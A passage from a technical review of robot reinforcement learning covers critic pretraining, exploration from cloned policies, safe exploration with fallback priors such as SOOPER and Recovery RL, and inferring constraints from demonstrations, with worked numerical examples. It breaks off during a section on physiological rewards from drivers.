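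Two later studies separated the effect of pretraining the policy from that of pretraining the critic. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, July 2026) compared two agents that had the same cloned policy and the same offline data. One agent's critic had trained on the data beforehand, and the other's started from random parameters. On six simulated manipulation tasks, the pretrained critic brought little or no improvement, and on several it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave later disappeared.

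A critic estimates the value of an action by assuming that a particular policy will take over afterwards. Suppose the cloned policy presses the latch but then pulls only 20% of the time. Its critic values pressing at 0.2. If prying at the edge with the gripper opens the drawer 30% of the time, the critic rates prying higher. Once the robot has learned to pull after every press, pressing is worth 1, so the old critic has been steering it away from the better action.

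Dong and colleagues tested whether a better starting policy would solve the problem. They trained a policy to nearly 100% success, then trained its critic until the critic stopped changing. The critic's preferences were close to those of a critic from successful reinforcement learning, but not the same. Three ways of optimising the policy against the critic before practice didn't close the gap.

A more successful approach trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran all of them, and trained the critic on the pooled attempts. Because the policies differ slightly, the pooled data include more than one action for similar situations. Performance after fine-tuning was on average 1.26 times as high as with ordinary critic pretraining. However, this method runs several imperfect policies in the environment before learning begins, which would add wear and risk on a real robot.

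Li, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four other algorithms in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (August 2026). They kept a cloned policy and gave it a fresh critic, which they first trained on the offline data for 0.5% of the total training steps. On one simulated puzzle, an algorithm called FQL reached about 70% success with the fresh critic and less than 40% with the inherited one. The clearest gains across algorithms came on a task with three blocks.

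The two approaches mostly tied on three tasks from Mandlekar and colleagues' collection, using demonstrations from several people. The exception was fitting a square nut over a rod, where the fresh critic did substantially better with one algorithm. These results are stronger evidence that lengthy critic pretraining is unnecessary with human data than that it is harmful.

An untrained critic's first scores are arbitrary and can make a good policy worse. Li and colleagues expected to have to shield the policy from the critic during the warm-up, but found that letting the critic influence it generally improved later learning. Both studies took place in simulation, where a few bad updates do no harm. A critic can still learn from offline data, as Dong's random critic did once practice began. The results also don't rule out a benefit from specially calibrated critics such as Cal-QL's.

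### Widening a cloned policy before practice

A good critic can't help a policy that never produces the right action. Hong and colleagues found in May 2026 that cloning often produces such policies. A clone needs to be precise in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it may concentrate its probability just as narrowly on the wrong actions and leave almost none for the action that would work. On one simulated task where a cube started outside its usual area, their ordinary clone never succeeded, however many attempts they allowed it.

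Adding random noise to the actions gives every movement some chance, but a series of unrelated jerks seldom adds up to a useful reach. Hong and colleagues add noise to the policy's input instead. If $c$ is the input, such as the features of a camera image and an instruction, the policy receives

$$\tilde c=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,c+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;w$$

where $w$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\bar\alpha=1$, the policy sees the input unchanged and acts like an ordinary clone. As $\bar\alpha$ falls, similar situations become hard to tell apart, so the policy starts to use movements that people made in any of them. Near zero, the input carries no information and the policy draws from all the recorded movements.

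Suppose the latch robot presses once in 1,000 tries, but 5% of the movements in its recordings are presses, mostly of buttons. With maximum input noise, it would press once in 20 tries. The press would also be coherent, because it comes from a recording. But the other 19 tries would draw on movements that people made in different situations, and a wipe that was safe on an empty table may sweep a glass off this one. If the recordings contain no presses, input noise will not produce one.

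The robot therefore needs different amounts of noise at different moments. During practice, a second policy learns how much noise to add at each step, while the cloned policy stays fixed. In one test, a real arm had to put a toy sausage in a pot, but the cloned policy almost always reached for a carrot. After training, the second policy added a lot of noise during the reach and less once the gripper held the sausage, since the cloned policy could already place an object in the pot.

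On three real tasks, including putting a toy shrimp in a drawer, TMRL's success rate rose to nearly 100% within an hour of practice. DSRL, which adjusts a frozen policy but can't go beyond the actions that policy already produces, failed to learn any of them. TMRL was also the only method tested that made progress on the long simulated task that RLPD failed. Hong and colleagues warn that borrowing actions from other situations can be unsafe, and say the method needs a safety filter or a model that predicts consequences before anyone can use it reliably.

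Luo, Sun and Song (2026), in *DF-ExpEnse*, take a more cautious approach and explore only among actions that the pretrained policy proposes. The policy generates several candidates, and a group of critics scores each one by

$$e(a)=\min_i Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a)$$

where the second term measures how much the critics disagree. Suppose two critics both value a slow pull at 0.6, while they value a press at 0.5 and 0.9. With $\alpha=1$, the pull scores 0.6 and the press scores $0.5+0.2=0.7$, so the robot tries the press and learns which critic was right. This speeds up learning in simulation compared with always choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

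As training continues, a policy tends to settle on fewer kinds of movement, and its candidate actions become too similar for the choice between them to matter. Luo and colleagues therefore draw some candidates from the original clone throughout training. Their method suits a clone that sometimes proposes the right action, while TMRL is for one that almost never does. Disagreement between critics is also a poor way to identify dangerous actions, because the formula gives a bonus to the actions whose results are least certain.

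### Gains on seen and unseen tasks

Most of these experiments test whether a robot gets better at the task it practises. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also tests the agent on kinds of task it didn't practise. The agent starts as a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is first trained on embodied knowledge, then practises in two simulators. In one it plans household chores by choosing commands such as "find a towel", and in the other it moves a robot arm.

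The agent practised basic tasks, tasks with complicated instructions and tasks that depend on visual details. The researchers kept tasks that need common sense or spatial reasoning out of training. The table gives average success rates in per cent. "Enriched" means recorded attempts with added reasoning, plus exercises about the same simulator.

| Training | Chores, seen | Chores, unseen | Arm, seen | Arm, unseen |
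|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain recordings | 59.3 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 7.3 |
| Plain recordings, then practice | 64.0 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
| Enriched recordings | 62.0 | 47.0 | 45.1 | 32.3 |
| Enriched recordings, then practice | 68.7 | 60.0 | 51.4 | 43.8 |

Without prior knowledge, practice achieved nothing. Enriching the recordings helped far more on unseen tasks than on seen ones. After practice, enrichment added 24 points on unseen chores and less than 5 on seen ones. For the arm, it added about 22 points on unseen tasks and about 7 on seen ones.

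With the enriched prior, practice also helped more on unseen chores than on seen ones, adding 13 points compared with about 7. Chen and colleagues found that agents that were better before practice were usually better afterwards. But agents with a better prior don't always gain more from practice. On unseen arm tasks, practice added almost 15 points to the plain prior and less than 12 to the enriched one.

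Much of the knowledge added in *ERA* came from machines. The plain recordings consist of 913 household attempts and 622 arm attempts. For the household tasks, GPT-4o wrote a description, a reflection and a plan for every step. It also wrote explanations for about 48,000 exercises in which the agent had to fill in a missing action or put shuffled actions in order. For the arm, GPT-4o often described the scene inaccurately, so a program generated the descriptions from the simulator's records. *ERA* is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge can improve generalisation, but much weaker evidence about human data.

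How the agent practised mattered as much as the prior. It reached 60% success on unseen chores only with extra rewards for partial progress and penalties for impossible actions. When it was rewarded only for finishing, its success rate on them was 46%, about the same as before practice.

Chen and colleagues also trained their best pretrained model with VAGEN, another reinforcement learning method. Success rose from 62% to 66% on chores the agent had practised, but fell from 47% to 33% on unseen chores and from 32% to 9% on unseen arm tasks.

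## Exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

A penalty for leaving the prior is the same for a useful press and a damaging jerk if both were equally rare in the recordings, so the robot may break something before its critic learns that a movement is harmful. Safe exploration means gathering the experience needed to improve while keeping damage within an acceptable limit. One way to do this is to give the robot a cautious policy that takes over whenever the learner's next action looks too risky.

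### A budget for damage

A constrained decision process keeps damage separate from reward. Each action has a reward $r$ and also a cost $c$, such as 1 for knocking the cabinet and 50 for cracking its front panel. The designer sets a budget $d$ and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

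where $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward and $J_c$ the expected discounted cost.

Subtracting damage from the reward lets a policy make up for damage with a higher reward. Suppose each unit of damage takes 0.1 off the reward. A careless policy with a reward of 8 and 20 units of damage then scores 6, which beats a careful policy with a reward of 5 and 2 units of damage, which scores 4.8. A limit of 10 units of damage would rule out the careless policy regardless of its reward.

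Many methods meet the budget only once training is over. Safe exploration requires it of every policy $\pi_n$ that the robot uses along the way:

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\qquad\text{for } n=1,\dots,N$$

The robot may fail to open the drawer for a week, but it has to stay within the budget from its first attempt.

Because $J_c$ is an average, a budget of 1 still permits a policy that does no harm in 99 attempts and incurs a cost of 100 in the hundredth (ignoring the discount). If that one accident is unacceptable, the designer needs to limit its probability instead.

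### Learning from a teacher without deliberate exploration

Abbeel and Ng (2005) argued in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that a demonstration can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. At the time, the leading algorithms with performance guarantees drove a system into every situation they had not yet modelled accurately. For an autonomous helicopter, some of those situations end in a crash. The first crash in their own helicopter project happened during exploration, although a person was flying. The pilot was moving the control sticks through their full range to test the helicopter's limits, and the strain broke the rotor head apart in mid-air.

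In this method, a teacher first demonstrates the task. A program uses the recordings to model how the system responds to commands, then finds the policy that earns the most reward in that model. The program runs this policy on the real system and stops learning if the policy does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise, it adds the new recordings to its data and repeats the process, so every policy it tries is its best attempt at the task.

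In the proof, enough demonstrations make the model accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly. The chosen policy scores at least as well as the teacher in the model. If it does clearly worse in reality, the model must have been wrong about a situation the policy reached, and the new recordings help correct that error. The model can be wrong in this way only a limited number of times, so with high probability the method ends with a policy within a chosen margin of the teacher's performance, after a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

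The theorem requires a known reward, enough teacher trials, and one of two simple kinds of system. The system must either have finitely many states and actions, or have a next state that is a linear function of the command and of known features of the current state, plus noise. A robot that acts on raw camera images fits neither description well. But the teacher doesn't have to be skilled. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad ones that happen to pass through the right situations.

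The theorem limits how many rounds can fail, but not how much damage each failure does. Suppose the demonstrations all show gentle pulls on the drawer, and a linear model fitted to them predicts that pulling harder opens it faster. The best policy in that model pulls as hard as the motors allow and may tear the drawer off its rails. The next model will be more accurate, but the drawer will already be broken. On this point, Abbeel and Ng relied on experience, writing that such policies tend to be "more benign" in practice and that none of the many dozens they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had.

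### Allowing what a trusted policy can undo

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed training a baseline policy on a small set of demonstrations, then limiting how far the learner could deviate from it while exploring. They also warned that sophisticated exploration may be more dangerous than random noise, because a coherent bad plan can do more harm than a series of unrelated actions. That concern applies to TMRL's borrowed movements.

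Distance from a baseline is only a rough guide to danger. Pressing a drawer front is very different from pulling it but does no harm. Pulling slightly too hard may crack the handle, even though it is close to the demonstrated action. Another of their proposals, trusted policy oversight, instead lets the learner take any action from which a trusted policy could recover. The designer needs to have that policy and a model of the environment. For example, a helicopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can still pull out in time.

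For simple systems, a fixed rule may be enough, such as making an aircraft climb whenever it gets close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues noted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A household robot faces too many possible accidents for anyone to list.

### How SOOPER decides when to switch

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) developed the idea of a trusted policy into an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts from a cautious prior policy $\hat\pi$, which can come from a simulator or from offline data. They made the prior cautious by penalising actions with uncertain consequences. For the simulator version, they varied physical properties such as a pole's length or a motor's strength, and added a penalty wherever the variations led to different predictions. For the offline version, they fitted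 a model to the data and penalised actions whose results it couldn't predict confidently.

SOOPER also learns a world model, using several networks instead of one. Their disagreement, $\sigma_n$, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The algorithm uses it to make a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ now and letting the prior control everything afterwards:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

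The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts as danger. If the networks' predictions differ about what will happen when the arm passes a glass, the estimated cost rises even if no glass has ever broken.

Before each action, SOOPER adds this estimate to the discounted cost $C_t$ that the attempt has already incurred. The learner's action goes ahead only if

$$C_t+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

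and otherwise the prior chooses the action.

For example, suppose a robot at its second decision ($t=1$) has a budget of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost so far of 6. An action with a predicted cost of 5 gives $6+0.9\times5=10.5$, which exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. An action with a predicted cost of 4 gives 9.6, so the learner may take it. After any action that passes this test, the prior can still finish within the budget, according to the pessimistic estimate. The learner can therefore enter situations that the prior alone would avoid, just as the helicopter can dive.

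The factor $\gamma^t$ makes the rule more lenient later in an attempt. At $t=10$, a predicted cost of 5 adds only 1.7 to the discounted total. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same collision at the start. The guarantee covers this discounted total, so it offers little protection against late accidents in long tasks.

Between real attempts, the learner practises inside the world model. An imagined attempt ends as soon as the rule would have switched to the prior, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. If the prior would earn 8 from there and a route that never triggers the switch would earn 12, the learner does better by taking that route. In experiments, SOOPER relied on the prior less and less as training went on. Without these early endings, the learner kept running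 up high costs on two tasks, because it could not learn from practice when the prior would take over.

A pessimistic rule may initially block even the best safe policy. SOOPER therefore rewards the learner for visiting uncertain situations, as long as the rule allows it. In the example above, suppose an action's true cost is 3 and uncertainty adds 2. The predicted cost is then 5, so the rule blocks the action. Once experience in similar situations has reduced the added amount to 1, the predicted cost is 4 and the rule allows the action.

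Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as it gains experience.

### Results with simulator priors and offline priors

Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulators, then tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with different physics, including making a humanoid walk and steering a robot past obstacles. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that stayed within the limit. The costs are averages over 128 attempts, so individual attempts may have exceeded the limit. In a further test, SOOPER kept to its limit while controlling a cart and pole from small greyscale images.

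SOOPER also learned to drive a real remote-controlled car, sending it 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Collisions counted toward a safety limit in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed counted four times as much. Across five training runs, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and stayed within the limit throughout.

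Only two tests used priors from offline data. One used 2 million recorded steps from a simulated navigation task, and SOOPER again outperformed the other methods while staying within the limit. The other used 25,000 steps from the real car, and SOOPER improved on the prior without violating the constraint. Wendl and colleagues call the car data "expert" on their project page, but they collected it with the policy they had trained in the simulator. They don't say who or what collected the 2 million steps, and they don't describe using human recordings in any experiment.

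The prior also made learning faster. In one test, the researchers halved the size of the goal that a simulated robot had to reach. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task within the 200 episodes allowed, even with a safe fallback. Another agent started from the prior but used a simple braking routine as its fallback. It stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the prior as both starting point and fallback.

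### What the guarantee assumes

SOOPER's guarantee assumes that the prior satisfies the constraint under every model of the world that is plausible at the start. Demonstrations are one possible source of such a prior, and Wendl and colleagues cite research on learning safe behaviour from them. But a policy trained on human demonstrations isn't necessarily safe.

An operator who opens the drawer 50 times without an accident could still have a true accident rate of almost 6%, because at that rate 50 clean attempts in a row would happen about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts. That would still be the operator's accident rate, not the clone's, and the clone makes mistakes of its own. Collectors also often discard failed attempts, so the operator may have had several accidents that don't appear in the dataset.

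The prior also has to work in unusual situations, because SOOPER switches to it when the learner is already close to an unsafe state. If the prior was cloned only from demonstrations in which the drawer opened smoothly, its training data has no examples of how to recover when the drawer is tilted on its rails.

Recordings also leave many facts about the world unknown. If every demonstration uses a loose drawer, the recordings don't show what happens with a stiff one. A person who felt the resistance would ease off, but a clone trained without force data might keep pulling. To meet the assumption, the prior would have to be safe with every drawer that is plausible given the recordings.

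The world model has to be reliable too. The proof assumes that the real world stays within the model's stated uncertainty, and that the designer knows how abruptly costs and movements can change. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from disagreement between networks, which can all make the same mistake about something none of them has encountered. In the cart-and-pole task, larger weights on uncertainty kept the agent within the limit consistently, while smaller ones brought more reward. The method withstood random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum command, although neither the prior's training nor the proof had allowed for them. The researchers say this depends on a sufficiently conservative prior.

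### How often an imitation-trained policy violates constraints

Imitation alone can produce a policy that is far too unsafe to serve as a fallback. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in simulated houses, where a robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. They counted five kinds of violation: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment.

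The starting policy, SPOC, had learned its actions by imitating expert behaviour in simulation, not from human recordings, though its DINOv2 visual encoder had learned from photographs. The table shows success rates in per cent and average violations per attempt.

| Training | Find: success | Find: violations | Pick up: success | Pick up: violations | Fetch: success | Fetch: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
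| Imitation only | 43.0 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Then practice for reward alone | 82.2 | 12.4 | 91.2 | 7.1 | 60.5 | 43.4 |
| Then practice with violations subtracted from reward | 75.0 | 4.8 | 91.8 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 18.2 |
| Then safety training | 86.5 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 63.7 | 8.1 |

The imitation-trained policy committed between 10 and 14 violations per attempt. In a breakdown by type, about 94% involved tight corners or obstacles out of view, so most were probably bumps rather than serious accidents. The scoring weights all violations equally, whether the robot brushes a wall or touches a hot stove.

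Practising for reward alone made the robot much better at fetching but tripled its violations on that task. After safety training, the robot committed 86% fewer violations than the imitation-trained policy for finding, 96% fewer for picking up and 42% fewer for fetching. Adding the three averages together gives a reduction of 73%. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of 83.58% relative to practice for reward alone.

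Their safety training subtracts violations from the reward with a weight $w$ that changes during learning. If $b$ is the limit and $\alpha$ a step size, each update sets

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\alpha\,(J_c-b)$$

With a step size of 0.035, an average cost of 12 against a limit of 2 raises the weight by 0.35. Once the cost falls below the limit, the weight starts to fall, though never below zero. The researchers set each limit at 20% of the cost reached by training for reward alone. Based on the table, the limit for fetching allows almost nine violations per attempt, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe by household standards.

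This method doesn't make exploration safe. On the finding task, the average number of violations usually fell below the limit only after about a million of the 15 million training steps. The robot also needed practice with hazards to learn to avoid them. After training in simple single rooms without the special hazards, it averaged 5.0 violations per attempt instead of 1.9. Violations during training are acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them.

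The robot's training carried over to unfamiliar conditions with mixed results. On the finding task, violations rose from 1.9 to 3.2 when colours, lighting and materials all changed. On the fetching task, new colours alone raised them to 15.3. That is more than the imitation-trained policy committed in familiar scenes, although that policy rarely completed the task. On tasks it could not complete, the safety-trained robot averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 14.6 after imitation alone and 71.7 after practice for reward alone.

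Later papers criticise this approach for reasons that also explain the appeal of a fallback policy. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training treats safety as a soft objective, with nothing to enforce the limits once the robot is working. *SafeDojo* (2026) points to unsafe exploration in constrained learning without a world model, and trains a VLA using safety costs predicted by a video world model. *ShieldVLA* (2026) separates reward-seeking from recovery, much as SOOPER does. Its policy pursues reward inside an estimated safe region and concentrates on recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised success by 13 percentage points.

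## Learning what to avoid from offline data

Ordinary demonstrations mostly show success, so they seldom show a robot where safe behavior becomes dangerous. A movement missing from the recordings may be harmful, or the operator may not have needed it. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information by recording failures on purpose, inferring what demonstrators made an effort to avoid, and measuring how people's bodies react to risk.

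### Recording failures before practice begins

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained agents on recorded accidents before they practised a task. From these recordings, a risk critic learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a constraint violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\,c_{t+k}\right]$$

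Here $c$ is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 in any other. An attempt ends at its first violation, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. The factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ discounts future violations the way an ordinary discount factor discounts future reward.

During practice, a task policy trained only to earn reward proposes each action. If the action's estimated risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead to lower the estimate. In one simulated navigation task, the researchers set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then has a risk of $0.8^5=0.33$, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the risk is 0.26, so the task policy keeps control. A collision with a 50% chance of happening triggers recovery only when it is at most two steps away.

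Switching between policies complicates learning. For example, the task policy might propose pushing the gripper towards a glass, and the recovery policy might pull it back. If the robot stores the retreat as the action, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep repeating it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed push with the result of the retreat, so the task policy learns that pushing there makes no progress on the task. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

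Scripts rather than people produced the failures. For the navigation tasks, a script placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task of lifting one block from a group, a script guided the gripper to the block and added noise to its movements nearby, so that blocks were likely to topple. Of the 20,000 steps recorded for this task, 363 contained a violation. The researchers also used a physical surgical robot, which they describe as expensive and delicate. A script guided its arm towards plastic obstacles, so the real arm went through collisions before learning started. Of the 6,000 steps recorded on the robot, 649 contained a violation, though several may belong to one collision.

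To compare methods, the researchers used the ratio

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times in the physical test, which had three runs per method. But the same ratio can describe very different behaviour. Ten successes with no violations give a ratio of 11, and so do 109 successes with nine violations. The paper plots the violation totals as curves without giving the numbers. The curves show Recovery RL among the safest methods on every simulated task, and any method with fewer violations also had fewer successes.

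A separate test on the block task measured how much the recorded failures helped. The comparisons above couldn't, because every competing method with a risk critic received the same recordings. Performance fell sharply when the risk critic and recovery policy started practice untrained, and much less when they had trained on the recordings but stopped learning during practice. Most of what the agent needed to know about danger therefore came from the offline data. The agent did well even with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. The smaller set contained only about 18 violations, if they were equally common in both sets.

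The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. On the block task, at least 95% happened after the recovery policy had taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot couldn't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor in such cases. On the physical arm, none happened during recovery. The critic had missed the danger, so nothing would have prompted a call to the supervisor.

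### Skills that exclude unsafe actions

PARROT, one of the skill methods described earlier, learns only from successful trials. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) explains that this can be dangerous because, if unsafe actions never appear in training, training does not lower their probability, and networks of this type sometimes give a high probability to data unlike anything in their training set. When tested on recordings it had not seen, PARROT rated unsafe actions as likely.

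SAFER keeps PARROT's invertible function from codes to actions but trains it on labelled examples of both safe and unsafe actions. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\bigl[\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s,c)-\lambda\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,c)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(c\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\bigr)$$

The first term makes safe actions more likely, and the second makes unsafe ones less likely. The variable $c$ is a summary of recent camera images $\Lambda$, not the violation signal of the previous method. The images may show an obstacle that the gripper now hides. The last term keeps the summary close to a standard distribution.

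With $\lambda=0.1$, for example, cutting an unsafe action's probability from 10% to 1% improves the objective by 0.23, about as much as raising a safe action's probability from 50% to 63%. Each further tenfold cut adds another 0.23, without limit. Training can therefore become unstable, so the researchers froze the second term whenever it began to diverge.

The researchers tested SAFER on simulated tasks based on the children's game Operation, in which a robot has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. They used a script with random noise to collect 1,000,000 steps of training data, and labelled each step as safe or unsafe. The agent then practised six of the harder tasks for 50,000 steps each. It received a reward for success but no signal when it touched the container, so it could learn about safety only from the recorded data. The table gives the average number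 of violations during practice, and the totals are sums of those averages.

| Method | Recordings used | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | None | 2,045 | 876 | 1,055 | 2,736 | 2,188 | 756 | 9,656 |
| PARROT | Safe successes | 6,332 | 307 | 13 | 541 | 2,414 | 932 | 10,539 |
| PARROT with the variable $c$ | Safe successes | 5,929 | 1,576 | 1,039 | 5,056 | 2,796 | 2,085 | 18,481 |
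| SAFER | Safe and unsafe | 610 | 51 | 10 | 455 | 1,707 | 7 | 2,840 |

SAFER had 71% fewer violations than learning from scratch. It succeeded in 21% to 89% of attempts, depending on the task, while PARROT never exceeded 34% and learning from scratch almost never succeeded. The fairest test of the unsafe recordings compares SAFER with the version of PARROT that has the same variable $c$, and SAFER had 85% fewer violations in that comparison. Against ordinary PARROT, the differences on Tasks 3 and 4 are smaller than the variation between runs.

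On Task 1, an agent with a PARROT prior trained on safe successes committed three times as many violations as an agent with no prior. Slack and colleagues attribute this to PARROT making some unsafe actions likely. Another possible reason is that an agent with a useful prior reaches into the container with its gripper, while one without it moves around elsewhere and touches nothing. The unsafe recordings also have to be labeled, since violations rose when the researchers added unsafe steps from successful attempts to PARROT's training data without marking them as unsafe.

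SAFER also restricts the codes the agent may choose, with the aim that at most 15% of the resulting actions are unsafe. This limit is very loose, since it would allow 7,500 violations in 50,000 steps, more than any average in the table. The skills made safe behaviour easier to learn, but exploring with them at random was still unsafe. Another agent, which took 90% of its actions directly from SAFER's skills without learning which to choose, averaged about 23,100 violations over the six tasks.

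### How much failure data an agent needs

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, studied the amount and source of offline data on three simulated navigation tasks. Their agent learns from runs that reach the goal and runs that deliberately hit an obstacle. It uses the successful runs to learn a safe set, the situations from which it expects to be able to finish the task. It uses the collisions to learn which situations break the rules. A planner then looks for a route that stays inside the safe set.

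With too little data, the agent stopped exploring. On the simplest task, steering a point around a block, it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. It often missed the goal at first, and each miss shrank its safe set. After 50 updates, it rated nearly every move as unsafe and stayed at the start, so it avoided accidents but never learned the task.

The proposed remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes recent attempts from the agent's memory when their rewards are too low. This keeps the safe set open, and 25 demonstrations were then enough on the simplest task. On a harder task, where the agent controls its acceleration, it learned to reach the goal with 125 demonstrations, though it had failed with any number without the remedy. However, low-scoring attempts may include collisions, so the method may also delete evidence of danger. The published results cover rewards rather than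 violations, so they don't show whether this happens.

The data-quality experiments by Quessy and colleagues don't establish the best mix of successes and failures. The researchers used 200 demonstrations, half of each, and varied the source rather than the proportions. One dataset came from hand-written controllers, and another from an agent that had first practised a variety of movements for 4 million steps. The agent trained on this more varied dataset took longer to reach the goal reliably, but after 50 rounds of practice it had a larger safe set. On a real robot, those 4 million steps would involve many collisions.

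Recording failures causes some damage before training begins, and a fair count has to include it. Over the six SAFER tasks, the prior prevented about 6,800 violations compared with learning from scratch. If more than 0.7% of the million recorded steps contained a violation, collecting the data caused more violations than the prior prevented on those tasks. On a real robot, this may be acceptable if the recorded collisions are slow and the same data prevents damage in many later tasks, but not if the failures involve people.

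### Inferring constraints from detours

People also reveal what they consider off limits without having an accident. If an operator repeatedly takes a longer route when a shorter one is open, something is probably wrong with the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the robot knows the demonstrator's reward $R$ but not the constraints, and that the demonstrator chooses a route $\xi$ with probability

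$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'\text{ allowed by }C}e^{R(\xi')}}$$

where $C$ is the set of constraints. Forbidding a route that nobody took removes a term from the denominator and makes the observed routes more probable. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time, starting with the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

A small grid shows what offline data can and can't reveal about what to avoid. A gripper has to carry a cup from the left side of row B to the right side. It can move up or down only in the outer columns, so it has to cross the middle column in a single row. Each step carries a penalty of 1. In three demonstrations, the operator moves the gripper up to row A, across, and back down to row B.

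| Row | Left | Middle | Right | Steps if crossing here | Expected share with nothing forbidden | Effect of forbidding the middle cell on the demonstrations' likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Visited | Visited | Visited | 4 | 10.5% | Would rule them out |
| B | Start | Unvisited | Goal | 2 | 77.6% | 89 times higher |
| C | Unvisited | Unvisited | Unvisited | 4 | 10.5% | 1.4 times higher |
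| D | Unvisited | Unvisited | Unvisited | 6 | 1.4% | 1.04 times higher |

The operator never visits the middle cell in rows B, C or D, but only the one in row B looks forbidden, because the operator took two extra steps each time to avoid it. The cell in row D is on such a long route that the operator would hardly ever use it anyway, so the demonstrations would look the same whether it was empty or held a lit candle.

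Row C is harder to interpret. Once the algorithm has forbidden the middle cell in row B, also forbidding the one in row C makes three demonstrations 6.7 times more likely, and ten identical demonstrations about 550 times more likely. But the operator may just have a habit of lifting a cup over things, and the more often they repeat it, the more it looks like a rule.

Forbidding another unvisited cell never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations in this model. An algorithm that only maximised this likelihood would end up forbidding every cell the demonstrators didn't visit, so Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints once the improvement becomes small. The robot can still enter dangerous places if they stop too early, and avoids harmless ones if they stop too late.

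Later methods, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, replace the list of cells with a neural network that scores how acceptable each action is in each state. The network can handle continuous movements. These methods typically train a policy to maximize reward under the current constraints, then add constraints where it does things the demonstrators never did. A real robot trained this way would try the shortcuts that people avoided. The methods also still depend on knowing the demonstrator's goal. If the operator went through row A to pick up a spoon, the detour isn't evidence that row B should be avoided.

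### Learning from a driver's pulse

A person's body often reacts to danger before an accident, and even when no accident follows, so these reactions give information about near misses that a record of actions leaves out. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) builds a reward from them. Four licensed drivers each drove through a simulated maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When someone is startled or anxious, less blood flows to the fingers and the pulse wave narrows. In one recording, the wave began to narrow before the driver hit a wall while swerving around an obstacle.

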